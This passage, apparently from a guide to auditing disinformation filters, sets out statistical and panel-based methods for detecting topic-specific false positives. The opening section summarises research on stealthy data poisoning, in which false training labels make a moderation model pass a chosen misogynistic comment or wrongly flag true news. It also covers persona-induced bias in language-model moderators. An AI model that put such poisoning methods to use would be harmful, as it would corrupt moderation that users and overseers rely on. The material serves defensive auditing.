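*The perils of stealthy data poisoning attacks in misogynistic content moderation* (Enneifer, Baccini and colleagues, 2025) examines the opposite error, in which an attacker tries to get a particular misogynistic comment past the filter. The attack needs no trigger word, and on two datasets a small fraction of malicious training examples could be enough for it to succeed. The filter performed virtually the same on other comments, and the attack also worked when the researchers transferred it from one model to another.

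Poisoning can also target a single comment rather than a whole topic. The filter could then perform normally on average in a test of misogynistic comments and still let the chosen one through. Damage to a whole topic is easier to find if the auditor tests the right topic, because it affects many different posts.

### The evidence on disinformation filters themselves

Only one of these poisoning experiments deals with filters for false news. *Adversarial Data Poisoning for Fake News Detection* (Siciliano, Maiano and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an attacker could make a filter classify a true article as fake without altering the article. It considers a filter that keeps learning as new articles arrive, so false labels can enter the training data repeatedly.

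However, the experiment used 10,000 simulated articles instead of real news. Each article was a single number between 0 and 1, and the midpoint separated the true ones from the fake ones. The researchers tested two small models based on the logistic function, one limited to a simple dividing line and the other slightly more flexible. False labels on exact copies of the target article made both models misjudge it. False labels on clear-cut examples misled the simple model, but the flexible one still judged the target correctly. Flexibility protected the model in that case, contrary to the general pattern Gupta and colleagues found. Siciliano and colleagues called their results preliminary and planned to repeat the work on real news.

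Zhu and colleagues and Wan and colleagues studied real and fake news, and showed that disinformation filters can learn to associate a subject with a verdict. But neither study involved deliberately false labels. The measurements of target and collateral damage all come from other tasks, mainly movie reviews and toxic comments.

The same mechanism should operate in disinformation filters, because they learn from labels in the same way, but the size of the effect may differ. A movie review or an insult usually contains words that indicate its correct label, and this limits the effect of false labels. A true report about a recount, however, can read exactly like an invented one. A disinformation filter that uses only the text therefore has less evidence to counter a false label, so it may rely more on the topic and be damaged more than the movie-review classifier was.

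## Deciding which verdicts are wrong and how to count them

To count a filter's mistakes, an auditor has to know which posts are true. The auditor can't rely on the operator's labels for this, because they may be poisoned, and any false labels would hide the filter's mistakes. The auditor therefore has to base the reference set on evidence that is independent of the filter's label sources.

### Why existing labels are a poor substitute

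The quickest way to get a reference set is to borrow verdicts from a published list of unreliable news sites. If the operator used the same list, any tampering with it would affect both the filter and the audit. A different list avoids that problem, but the result depends heavily on which one is chosen. *Higher Ground?* (Bozarth, Saraf and Budak, 2020) compared five lists of fake news sites, using tweets about the two main candidates in the 2016 US presidential election. About half of the sites appeared on only one list, and 5.7% appeared on all five. Depending on the list, fake news made up between 2% and 40% of the news links in the tweets, mostly because the lists differed over sites that publish both true and false stories.

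Site ratings are also a poor guide to the accuracy of individual articles. For *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies*, Park, Mergerson and colleagues had journalism researchers check several hundred articles on US politics one at a time. Their verdicts matched the site's rating in only 51% of cases, about as often as random guessing would. Only 12 of the 76 articles from Bipartisan Report, a site rated "fake", contained serious falsehoods, compared with 32 of the 79 from News Busters, which was rated "real".

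Fact-checkers' articles are a better starting point. Even if the operator took labels from the same fact-checkers, the auditor can follow the articles' citations to the original documents and have other people judge those. The auditor should also keep the finished set from the operator until the test is over. Otherwise the operator could train the filter on it, and the filter would do well on those posts without improving on others.

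### Documented, disputed and false claims

A reference set for a political topic needs at least three categories, because many claims are neither clearly true nor clearly false. These are invented examples for the recount:

| Central claim of the post | Status | Evidence | Date of verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recount changed the margin by 112 votes | Documented | Certified result | 19 November |
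| The scanners misread faintly marked ballots | Disputed | Two expert reports that contradict each other | 25 November |
| The county destroyed its ballots before the recount | False | Storage log and the ballots themselves | 14 November |

The dates matter because evidence changes. Suppose a post on 12 November accurately states that the recount has found no errors. A week later the county certifies a corrected total, and the same sentence is now false. An auditor who applies the later verdict to the earlier post would excuse a filter that wrongly flagged it. A fair test uses the evidence available when the filter acted, so the set needs the dates of the post, the filter's verdict and each piece of evidence. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, gathered 75 existing datasets and found that only a small fraction included dates.

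Some claims are too vague to judge, such as one about what "the senator" said that doesn't identify the senator. Eight annotators working with Thibault and colleagues examined 1,230 claims from 29 datasets. Each found that at least half of the claims they saw were impossible to assess without searching for more information. Even with a web search, most of the datasets missed the researchers' lenient standard, which required three-quarters of the claims to be checkable. An auditor should leave out posts that are too vague to judge and report how many there were.

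Auditors should count disputed posts separately, because whether those posts are classed as factual can decide the result. Suppose a filter flags 10 of 100 documented posts and 40 of 50 disputed ones. Its false positive rate is 10% if the auditor counts only the documented posts as factual, and 33% if the disputed ones count too. The 80% rate on disputed posts isn't an error rate, but the auditor should report it separately because it may reveal a one-sided policy.

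The same problem affects mixtures of true and false statements. Park and colleagues classed 190 articles as fake, but only 21 were mostly false. The other 169 mixed accurate reporting with at least one misleading claim. Counting only mostly false articles as fake would have removed almost nine-tenths of the category.

### A politically mixed panel that judges blind

The panel deciding these cases should include people from different political sides, and each member should reach a verdict before discussing the case with the others. They need the post's text, its date and a file of evidence, but they shouldn't see the author's name, the filter's score or the training label. Blinding is incomplete on political topics because the wording often reveals the author's side, but it keeps the panel from copying the verdict under test.

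An auditor can weight the answers of a mixed panel to make up for unequal numbers on each side. Mosleh and Rand (2022), in *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, asked 970 Americans how trustworthy various news sites were. They averaged the ratings separately for people who preferred the Democrats and people who preferred the Republicans, then averaged the two results. If eight left-leaning judges accept a claim and two right-leaning judges reject it, a simple average gives 80% support, while this method gives 50%.

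For factual claims, though, auditors should treat the balanced average as a reason to recheck the evidence, not as the final verdict. If disagreement alone were enough to mark a claim as disputed, either side could remove an inconvenient fact from the set by rejecting it. Judges who dissent should have to cite a document that supports their view.

The auditor should publish how well the panel agreed. The plain percentage of matching verdicts can mislead when most posts belong to one category, so researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha:

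alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two judges each call 90% of posts factual, they would disagree on about 18% of posts by chance. If they actually disagree on 10%, alpha is 1 − 10/18, or about 0.44, even though they agree on 90% of posts.

In Park and colleagues' study, a journalism professor and two doctoral students, one of them a former professional fact-checker, practised together for four rounds before a final test on 110 articles. They reached an alpha of 0.91 on an article's political leaning and 0.73 on its credibility. So even trained people with time to check sources agreed less about credibility than about political leaning. An auditor should report alpha for each topic, since a high average can mask strong disagreement on one topic.

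An auditor should leave the verdicts to people, although replacing the panel with a language model would be far cheaper. The operator may have used a similar model to label the training posts, and such models can treat political sides unequally. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, gave leading models the same requests about paired subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, and had another model score how evenly they treated each pair. On a scale where 100% means no difference in framing, GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% and the best of the leading models 47.4%. These scores measure how models write about politics, and a model might still judge facts more evenly. An auditor could reasonably use one to collect documents for the panel.

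### False posts and disinformation

A false post is not necessarily disinformation. *SoK* (Xiao and Mayer, 2023), a review of 248 papers on automated detection, notes that researchers commonly use "misinformation" for any incorrect information, whatever the author's intent. A voter who repeats a wrong recount total by mistake has posted misinformation but not disinformation.

Intent is hard to read from a post. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, had five people judge 200 posts under separate criteria. On average, any two judges agreed in 71% of cases about whether the author had a harmful purpose, and in 83% about whether the post contained usable instructions for causing harm. Language models often missed harmful intent. In a set of online comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 25% of those with harmful intent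 and GPT-5.2 found 33%. These figures are approximate because the correct answers for that test came from another model's scores. Intent to harm isn't quite the same as intent to deceive, but a panel would probably find deception at least as hard to recognise.

An auditor can identify wrongly suppressed posts without judging the author's intent. Disinformation has to be false, so flagging a factual post is always an error. Intent matters for the opposite error, because a false post that the filter let through counts as a miss only if it was meant to deceive. The false positive rate is therefore more reliable than the false negative rate.

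One exception is a post that is accurate but misleading, such as one that correctly counts rejected ballots but omits that officials later accepted most of them. If the operator's rules cover missing context, the auditor should put these posts in a separate group.

### The overall rate and the topic rate

The auditor can then use the reference set to calculate the overall and topic false positive rates. Each rate is the number of flagged factual posts divided by the total number of factual posts, but the topic rate counts only posts on the topic.

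Suppose the set contains 10,000 factual posts, 200 of them about the recount. The filter flags 40% of the recount posts and 2% of the rest.

| Factual posts | Number | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the recount | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| About everything else | 9,800 | 196 | 2% |
| All | 10,000 | 276 | 2.76% |

The overall rate is an average of the two rates, weighted by the number of posts:

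0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 2% = 0.80% + 1.96% = 2.76%

A filter that treated the recount like any other subject would have an overall rate of 2%. The actual rate is 0.76 points higher, which looks like the effect of a slightly lower threshold, although true posts about the recount are twenty times as likely to be flagged as other true posts. Even if the filter flagged every true post about the recount, the overall rate would reach only 3.96%. Posts about the recount make up 2% of the true posts but 29% of the wrongly flagged ones.

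The auditor should compare the topic's error rate with the rate for the other 9,800 posts rather than with the overall rate, which includes the topic's errors. It also helps to calculate the rates separately for warnings, demotions and removals. The 40% estimate becomes more precise as the auditor tests more posts on the topic.

### Unequal flagging and unequal error

A platform may act against a larger share of one side's posts or accounts because that side posts more disinformation, so a difference in these shares doesn't by itself prove bias. Political disputes about moderation usually start from these simpler figures, and supporters of the side that faces more action often take the difference as proof of bias.

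A filter that flags two groups equally often can still be unfair to one of them. Suppose each group writes 1,000 posts, of which 50 are disinformation in group A and 200 in group B. A filter that catches 80% of the disinformation and wrongly flags 2% of the factual posts in both groups will flag 59 posts from group A and 176 from group B, about three times as many, even though its error rates are identical. If a second filter also catches 80% of the disinformation in each group but flags 176 posts from each, it must wrongly flag 136 of group A's 950 factual posts, or 14.3%, compared with 2% for group B.

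Real groups seem to differ in this way. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarises a *Nature* study of 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 US election. Half had used a hashtag supporting Trump and half one supporting Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the first group and 4.5% of the second. But the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites in the month before the election.

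Eight professional fact-checkers rated the quality of 60 news sites for the study. In case the fact-checkers were biased, Mosleh and the other researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and the result was much the same. They found similar patterns in seven other datasets covering 16 countries. They concluded that unequal suspensions are not evidence of bias, but they did not rule out some bias. They also cautioned that the users did not represent Americans in general.

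Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), two of whom had worked on the earlier study, list several good objections to this kind of evidence in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*. Most research relies on fact-checkers, journalists and academics, who may lean left. It judges whether a post is true by the quality of the site it links to, and it covers only posts with links, which are a small part of what people write. Balanced ratings by ordinary people partly answer the first objection but not the other two. The second is serious because Park and colleagues found that site ratings matched individual articles only half the time. Twitter could also suspend an account for reasons unrelated to misinformation.

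To meet these objections, Renault and colleagues turned to Community Notes, the system through which users of X (formerly Twitter) attach corrections to posts. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Of the 19,569 notes that passed this test between January 2023 and June 2024, 69.8% were on posts by Republicans and 30.2% on posts by Democrats. In a random sample of 474,394 posts, Republicans did not post more than Democrats. This evidence covers individual posts, with or without links, and doesn't depend on fact-checkers. But volunteers choose which posts to write notes about, so the evidence can't give the true share of misleading posts on either side.

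Together, the two studies make it likely that these groups differed in how much misinformation they shared. Neither measured how often a platform wrongly acted against each group's true posts, so the platforms could still have been biased. The false positive rate measures this. It is calculated only from true posts, so a group can't change its rate just by posting more false ones.

Overall accuracy lacks this advantage, as Park and colleagues' own detector illustrates. It classified 81.5% of liberal articles correctly but only 65.9% of conservative ones, a gap they interpreted as political bias. But 80% of the liberal articles in their collection were true, compared with 64% of the conservative ones. A program that called every article true, whatever its politics, would have shown almost the same gap.

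A difference in false positive rates between groups may come from an unintended weakness in the filter rather than from deliberate poisoning. For example, one group may more often quote false claims to rebut them. A filter that reacts to the quotations will flag more of that group's true posts, which harms the group even if no one intended it.

### How well published accuracy figures hold up

An operator may answer an auditor's doubts with a high accuracy figure. Such figures are common in research too. In Xiao and Mayer's review, about 70% of the papers that reported performance claimed more than 80% accuracy on at least one task. To test such results, Xiao and Mayer rebuilt several systems, including a neural network from 2021 that sorted news articles into real and fake.

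The network achieved 99.5% accuracy on its original collection of 45,000 articles, as its developers had reported. But every true article in that collection came from the news agency Reuters, so the network could succeed by recognising the agency's style. Xiao and Mayer gave it 100 new true articles from Reuters and 100 from *The New York Times*. Accuracy fell to 72.7% on the Reuters articles and 67.3% on the *Times* articles. Since all the articles were true, each mistake was a false positive. They then changed names, figures and other facts in half of the articles without altering the style, and accuracy dropped to about 50% on both sets, no better than guessing.

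Other datasets offer similar shortcuts. Thibault and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset, and on 12 datasets it predicted the verdicts suspiciously well. In one of these, TruthSeeker2023, nearly all tweets that mentioned politicians were labeled "false", and the labels varied more only for tweets that mentioned Trump. A filter trained on such data could behave as if someone had poisoned its labels, although the pattern came from how the data was collected.

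If a dataset's true and false posts come from different months, a model can also learn to tell them apart by each month's news events instead of by any sign of falsehood. *Yesterday's News* (2024) attributes the rapid decline of misinformation detectors on new material to their datasets, which lack the variety of real posts because reliable labels are so expensive. Fewer than 10% of the methods in Xiao and Mayer's review had been tested on current data, and fewer than 5% in real time. The few papers with real-time tests reported steep drops in performance.

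Xiao and Mayer left detectors based on large language models for later work, so their results apply mainly to trained classifiers. But a prompted model's score also depends on the test set. Thibault and colleagues ran GPT-4 with web search on many of their datasets. Its combined score for true and false claims was 88.6% on FEVER, a set of claims that people wrote from Wikipedia, and 34.3% on PHEME, a set of Twitter rumours. Newer models would presumably do better on both, but the gap still shows why an auditor should ask for the source and date of the operator's test posts, and then retest the filter on the reference set.

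### How far verdicts move with the written criterion

Rewording the rule changes some verdicts. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) tested this in *Alignment Inertia* with 500 health claims and two small language models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. They first asked each model whether to remove or allow each claim, without giving it any criteria. Llama removed 31.4% of the claims and Mistral removed 62.0%. The researchers then repeated the test under two policies. The looser policy allowed unproven claims and removed only those that contradict scientific consensus. The stricter one allowed only claims with mainstream support.

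Under the looser policy, Llama reversed 69.4% of its removals and Mistral 80.0%. Under the stricter one, Mistral reversed 67.4% of its decisions to allow a claim, but Llama reversed only 10.2%. If the models' other verdicts stayed the same, Mistral would remove about 12% of claims under the looser policy and about 88% under the stricter one, while Llama would remove about 10% and 38%.

Barreto and colleagues are probably too harsh in seeing the unchanged verdicts as resistance to instructions. If a model had first allowed a claim, they counted that claim as conflicting with the stricter policy, even though that policy also allows claims with mainstream support. Many of Llama's unchanged verdicts may therefore have been correct.

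Zhang and colleagues found clearer evidence that models neglect the criterion. They asked four models to judge the same posts once for harmful intent and once for usable instructions. When the correct answers differed, the models got both right in only 6% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. For example, Llama marked a question about how to kill someone and escape punishment as unsafe under both criteria, although the question expresses violent intent but contains no instructions.

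A model's explanation doesn't show whether it applied the rule. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) studied 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities sometimes use among themselves in a friendly way. Adding definitions of friendly and hostile use to the prompt changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. A filter's explanations may therefore cite a new policy while its decisions stay mostly the same.

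An auditor should obtain the exact rule in force when the filter judged each post and give the panel the same text. Otherwise, the panel and the filter may disagree because their rules were worded differently. This problem affects documented claims the least, because even the stricter health policy allowed claims with mainstream support. If a filter flags 40% of the documented posts about a recount, a change in how the operator treats unproven claims can't explain it.

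## Testing the filter from outside

An outside auditor can send posts to a disinformation filter and see the results, but can't see the labels it was trained on. Some operators provide a test connection, and some filters are commercial services that anyone can query. Otherwise the auditor has to publish posts from ordinary accounts and watch what happens to them. The auditor then checks whether the filter flags true posts about one topic more often than similar true posts about others. The reference set supplies the facts for these posts.

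### Writing matched pairs

The auditor begins by listing topics to test, including elections, court cases and health disputes from the period when the operator collected its labels, and subjects that draw many complaints about wrongful removal. The list should also include a few subjects that nobody has much reason to interfere with, such as road repairs, to show how the filter normally behaves. The auditor should finalize the list before submitting anything, because a topic added after the first results may have been chosen because of a chance run of errors.

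For each topic, the auditor writes matched pairs of posts that are similar in form and evidence and differ only in topic or political side. One post might read "The county certified its recount on 19 November, and the margin changed by 112 votes," and its partner "The county certified its school enrolment on 3 October, and the total changed by 112 pupils." Both must be true and should rest on the same kind of document.

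The choice of partner affects what the test can find. If false labels have biased the filter against posts about recounts in general, it will be just as likely to flag a partner post about a recount in another county, and the pair will show no difference. The enrolment post would reveal the problem, but not whether the filter is biased against posts about this recount or against all election news. Giving each recount post both a close and a distant partner helps to distinguish the two.

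In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial services that score text for hate speech, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Google offshoot Jigsaw, which runs Perspective. They made matched pairs by taking sentences that mentioned a marginalised group and replacing the group's name with that of a dominant group. This gave them 25,738 pairs from artificial sentences and 9,190 from real posts. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every service. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average increase was 0.24 for "gay" and 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+".

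A disinformation audit can't simply copy this method, because replacing one senator's name with another in a true sentence about a vote may make the sentence false. The auditor has to find two documented facts first and then write them in the same form.

Swapping single words can also miss a problem. Google's service wrongly flagged a very large share of harmless statements about Muslims, yet replacing the word "Muslim" barely changed its scores. Hartmann and colleagues suspected that it was reacting to related words such as "Islam", which the swap left in place. False labels on a topic could likewise affect dozens of words, including technical terms and the names of places and officials. An auditor should therefore write whole posts that discuss the topic as ordinary users do, rather than change one word in a template.

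### Submitting the posts and recording scores

The auditor submits the posts in random order, with the two members of each pair close together in time and from the same kind of account. The auditor should log each post's exact text, time, score and verdict, along with any action taken and the filter's version number if the operator gives one. If the filter is a prompted language model, some posts are worth submitting twice, because such models can give different answers to the same question.

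Testers can often find damage in a filter's scores that doesn't show in its verdicts. In the earlier example, false labels raised the score of posts about the recount to 0.55, just below the threshold for a warning, so a tester would notice the change only by seeing the scores. With the scores, the tester can also calculate how many true posts the filter would flag at any other threshold.

Hartmann and colleagues' results illustrate the difference. On ToxiGen, a set of partly machine-written statements that often express hatred indirectly, Perspective's verdicts missed 75.4% of the hateful statements. But its scores often distinguished hateful statements from harmless ones, since a randomly chosen hateful statement scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. Much of the problem was that the threshold was too high for this material.

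An auditor who compares scores also needs fewer posts. If the score on the recount post exceeds its partner's by 0.1 on average, and these differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, about 70 pairs would give a good chance of detecting the gap. But a gap in scores does harm only when it pushes posts over a threshold, so the auditor still has to measure the topic false positive rate.

The auditor should also include some posts known to be false. Otherwise a filter that has stopped working, or that never applied to the test account, would look fair. The auditor should submit these posts through a private test connection, since publishing them on a live platform would spread the falsehoods.

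### How many posts a test needs

Suppose the filter flags 8% of true posts about the recount and 3% of their partners. With 50 posts in each group, the auditor would expect about four flags against one or two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of posts needed depends on the significance level and power that the auditor chooses in advance. The significance level is the chance of reporting a difference when none exists, commonly set at 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference, commonly set at 80%.

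For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

n = [a√(2p(1 − p)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

In this formula, n is the number of factual posts in each group, p₁ and p₂ are the two false positive rates (0.08 and 0.03), and p is their average (0.055). The values of a and b come from the normal curve, the bell-shaped curve that describes chance variation in large samples. For a 5% significance level, a is 1.96, because 95% of the curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. For 80% power, b is 0.84, because 80% of the curve lies below that point.

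The two terms inside the square brackets come to 0.632 and 0.270. The square of their sum is about 0.813, and dividing that by 0.05², or 0.0025, gives about 325 posts per group.

Testing many topics raises the risk of a false alarm. If an auditor tests 40 healthy topics at the 5% level, about two will show a significant difference by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. Each topic is then tested at 0.05/40, or 0.125%, which raises a from 1.96 to 3.23 and the required sample to about 690 posts per group.

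The required number changes quickly with the size of the difference:

| False positive rate on the topic, compared with 3% on partner posts | Posts per group, one topic tested | Posts per group, 40 topics tested |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,510 | 3,180 |
| 8% | 325 | 690 |
| 15% | 90 | 190 |

Suppose the filter flags 26 of 325 recount posts and 10 of their 325 partners. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about six times in 1,000. That is strong evidence if the auditor tested only the recount. If the recount was one of 40 topics tested, the probability is above the corrected limit of 1.25 in 1,000, and the auditor should treat the result as a reason to test again.

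Testing 40 topics with 690 posts each takes 27,600 posts and as many partners, or 55,200 queries. At the $0.40 per 1,000 that Microsoft charged when Hartmann and colleagues tested its service, the queries would cost about $22. Most of the expense is in writing the posts and establishing that they are true.

An auditor can reduce this work by testing in two rounds. The first round uses the ordinary 5% level to pick out suspicious topics, and the second retests only those topics on fresh posts, with a correction for the smaller number. A damaged topic has to be flagged in both rounds, so with 80% power in each, the chance of detecting it is only 64%. Raising the power to 90% in each round brings this back to about 80%. The first round then needs 435 posts per topic and, if it flags three topics, the second needs about 560 for each. The total is roughly 19,000 posts on the topics instead of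 27,600.

The formula assumes that each post is independent evidence. Well-matched pairs can reduce the sample needed, because their shared wording cancels out some of the chance variation. If the filter flagged a recount post every time it flagged its partner, about 155 pairs would be enough to distinguish 8% from 3%. But near-copies of one post add little information, since the filter will probably treat them alike. If the auditor writes five versions of each post and the verdicts within each set of five have a correlation of 0.3, the sample has to be 2.2 times as large, or about 715 posts instead of 325.

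### Finding a topic that nobody has named

A list of candidate topics can't include a subject that nobody suspected, so the auditor submits a broad collection of true posts and checks whether the filter's errors concentrate in particular groups. A clustering program can group the posts by subject and wording, much as Jagielski and colleagues grouped movie reviews.

The auditor should group all the posts, including those the filter did not flag, because 30 errors on one subject would be alarming among 40 posts but not among 4,000. The auditor then calculates each group's false positive rate, reads the posts in the groups with the highest rates, and tries to identify what they have in common.

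Some groups will show high error rates by chance. If a filter wrongly flags 3% of posts on every subject, and the auditor sorts 5,000 posts into 100 groups of 50, there is about an 82% chance that at least one group will show a rate of 10% or more. The posts that raised suspicion about a group therefore can't also confirm it. The auditor has to describe the suspected subject, write new matched pairs about it and run the test again.

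A group's rate can also hide a high rate on a small topic within it, just as the overall rate can. If 20 posts in a group of 400 are about the recount, a rate of 40% on those 20 and 2% on the rest gives the group a rate of only 3.9%. Repeating the analysis with smaller groups may separate the recount from other election news, but each group then contains fewer posts, so chance affects its rate more.

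Hartmann and colleagues searched for causes using SHAP, which hides different words in a post and estimates how much each one contributed to the score. They grouped similar words, such as "woman" and "women", and ranked the groups. For Google's service, 26 of the 50 word groups that contributed most to wrong flags on one dataset were names of social groups. The analysis took more than a million queries, and two weeks of continuous requests for two of the services.

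Two of the researchers also read a sample of 928 wrongly flagged posts and sorted them by likely cause. Neutral sentences that merely mentioned a group made up 27% of the errors for Microsoft's service, and descriptive statements made up 35% for Google's. The researchers also found faults in the test data. Depending on the service, they considered 2% to 13% of the supposedly harmless posts hateful and were unsure about another 9% to 17%. An auditor who finds a cluster of errors should therefore have the panel review the posts again before concluding that the filter is at fault.

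### Testing for political side

Pairs of posts that differ in political side can reveal a bias that affects many topics. One post might report a counting mistake in a county run by Democrats and the other a similar mistake in a county run by Republicans. These pairs are especially useful for testing prompted language models, where a short instruction can bias the verdicts without changing overall accuracy much.

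Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, measured this effect in six openly available models. They gave each model thousands of short descriptions of imaginary people, asked it to answer a political questionnaire in character, and picked 400 personas with extreme results. Under every persona, three of the models then judged the same 10,000 text statements for hate speech, and the other three judged the same 458 memes.

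On the text statements, the personas hardly changed average accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model, was right 78.0% of the time without a persona and 78.3% with one. But it labelled 31.5% of the statements hateful under personas from the authoritarian right and 36.7% under personas from the libertarian left. Judging from the other published figures, its false positive rate was about 20% under the authoritarian-right personas and about 24% under the libertarian-left ones.

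The gap widened on 688 hateful posts about political groups. The same model recognised 61% of attacks on left-wingers under left-wing personas and 41% under right-wing ones. For attacks on right-wingers, it recognised 63% under left-wing personas and 76% under right-wing ones. A smaller Llama model flagged more of everything under left-wing personas, whichever side the posts attacked.

Every post in the political set was hateful, so the experiment could show which attacks the models missed but not whether a persona made them flag harmless political posts. Civelli and colleagues also chose the personas themselves, whereas an outside auditor usually can't see the operator's prompt. No platform is known to moderate with extreme personas. The finding still gives auditors a reason to compare a model's results across political sides, even when its accuracy hasn't changed.

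### Studying decisions a platform has already made

An auditor can collect decisions about other people's posts instead of submitting new ones. This captures real use on a scale few testers could match, but the platform determines which decisions are visible. Two older audits of Facebook's rules on political advertising show how much the choice of method affects the result.

In *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021), six people tried to place 238 ads on Facebook between September 17 and October 10, 2018. The ads had nothing to do with the US election, so Facebook had no reason to stop them under its political advertising policy. It wrongly prohibited ten, or 4.2%. Google, also tested in the study, prohibited none. The researchers couldn't tell whether Google was more accurate, had narrower internal rules or was not enforcing its policy at all, because they had no information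 about ads that broke the rules. With only 238 attempts, the data are also consistent with any true rate for Facebook from about 2% to 8%.

Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, collected 33.8 million ads from Facebook's public Ad Library between July 2020 and February 2021. Advertisers had to declare political ads, and Facebook looked for undeclared ones. Three of the researchers examined 300 US ads that Facebook had flagged as undeclared political ads. They judged 55% to be not political and 22% to be political, and could not agree on the remaining 23%. Many of the wrongly flagged ads were for ordinary products and services.

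The 55% is the false discovery rate, the share of flagged ads that were wrongly flagged. The false positive rate is the share of all non-political ads that Facebook flagged. If the 55% held in every country, about 40,000 ads would have been wrongly flagged, or only about 0.14% of the 29.6 million non-political ads in the collection. Both figures describe the same decisions, so a critic could quote the 55% and Facebook the 0.14%. The false discovery rate matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a flag, but the false positive rate is safer for comparing topics because it doesn't depend on how many political ads each topic attracts.

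Even with so much data, Le Pochat and colleagues saw only part of the process. They could see verdicts but not scores, and ads that Facebook stopped at its first review never reached the library. Facebook said it rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the US in the months before an election. The researchers also could not confirm that the library was complete. When they checked their collection against Facebook's separate data service for political ads, they found they had missed about a quarter of those ads, partly because the library's website would load no more than 7,800 ads from one advertiser at a time.

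### Thresholds, human reviewers and new versions

A platform's treatment of a post depends on more than the filter. Companies that sell moderation services often leave the threshold to the customer, as Hartmann and colleagues note, so a test of the service doesn't show what any particular website does with the scores. If a platform hides its scores, the auditor sees only its actions, and may not see all of those. Demotion is harder to spot than a warning label, because a post can reach few people for many other reasons.

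Human reviewers can hide the filter's errors. Suppose a filter flags 40% of true posts about the recount, and reviewers look at half of these and correct nine out of ten. The auditor will observe a rate of 22%. That figure is the right one for measuring harm to users, but it understates the damage to the filter. If the platform later replaces the reviewers with software, the rate could return to 40% without any change in the filter. Reviewers may also trust the filter too much and confirm its mistakes. The time between submission and verdict can help indicate whether a person reviewed a post, since a person is unlikely to have read one that the platform removed within a second.

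The filter may change during the test. If the auditor submits all the recount posts in March and all their partners in April, an update between the two could look like a topic effect. Submitting both members of a pair together prevents this. The auditor can also submit the same small set of posts every day and date an update by a sudden jump in their scores. Hartmann and colleagues ran their first two experiments in March and April 2024 and repeated them in June and July, with consistent results. They found no documentation of version updates for the services from Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI.

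A test of one version of a filter is weak evidence about a later version, and sometimes nobody can repeat the test. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day. After that date, researchers checking Hartmann and colleagues' results for Perspective will have only the saved scores.

Black-box testing, in which the auditor sees only the filter's inputs and outputs, also makes it hard to explain the findings. Hartmann and colleagues could show that words such as "gay" raised the scores. They suspected that the training data contained too many hateful examples with those words, but couldn't check without access to the data. An auditor who finds a high false positive rate on the recount is in the same position. The test shows that the filter treats the topic differently, but the cause could be deliberately false labels, honest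 labelling errors or a line in a prompt.

### When the operator recognises the auditor

An operator that knows which posts come from an auditor could treat them more carefully than the rest. It might send them to experienced reviewers, run them through a different version of the filter or fix errors only on the topics being tested. The audit results would then not reflect how the system treats ordinary users' posts. The risk is greatest when the auditor uses a test connection provided by the operator, because the operator knows that every query on it comes from a tester.

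Unequal treatment can be unintentional. New accounts that publish many similar posts look like spammers, and a platform may restrict them for that reason alone. Meta first said it suspended the No Kings account for posting at a high rate. An auditor who counted such a restriction as a disinformation verdict would overstate the false positive rate. The 2018 advertising audit used human testers instead of automating everything, partly to rule out Facebook's policies against inauthentic activity as an explanation for its results.

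The best check is to compare the test posts with posts from ordinary users. Volunteers can share their posts and what the platform did with them, and the panel can then pick out the true posts about the recount. If the filter flags 3% of the auditor's posts and 8% of comparable posts from volunteers, either the platform treats the two groups differently or the auditor's posts are unlike real ones. Either would undermine the test. The comparison needs about 325 posts in each group, as before.

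If the operator cooperates, the auditor can make a more direct check by picking posts at random from the platform's records, with the scores they received at the time, and submitting them again through the test connection. If the filter version hasn't changed, the scores should match, apart from any random variation in the model. The auditor has to choose the posts, because an operator could otherwise supply only those that match. Keeping some topics and posts back until the end also helps, so that the operator can't prepare for them.

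### What access European law provides

Outside testers have lost some of their older sources of data. X withdrew free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). By contrast, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to allow several kinds of scrutiny.

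The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people, use each month. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), these services must assess the "systemic risks" they create, including risks to civic debate, elections and human rights. They must also undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data and explain their algorithms to regulators. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the services under these rules.

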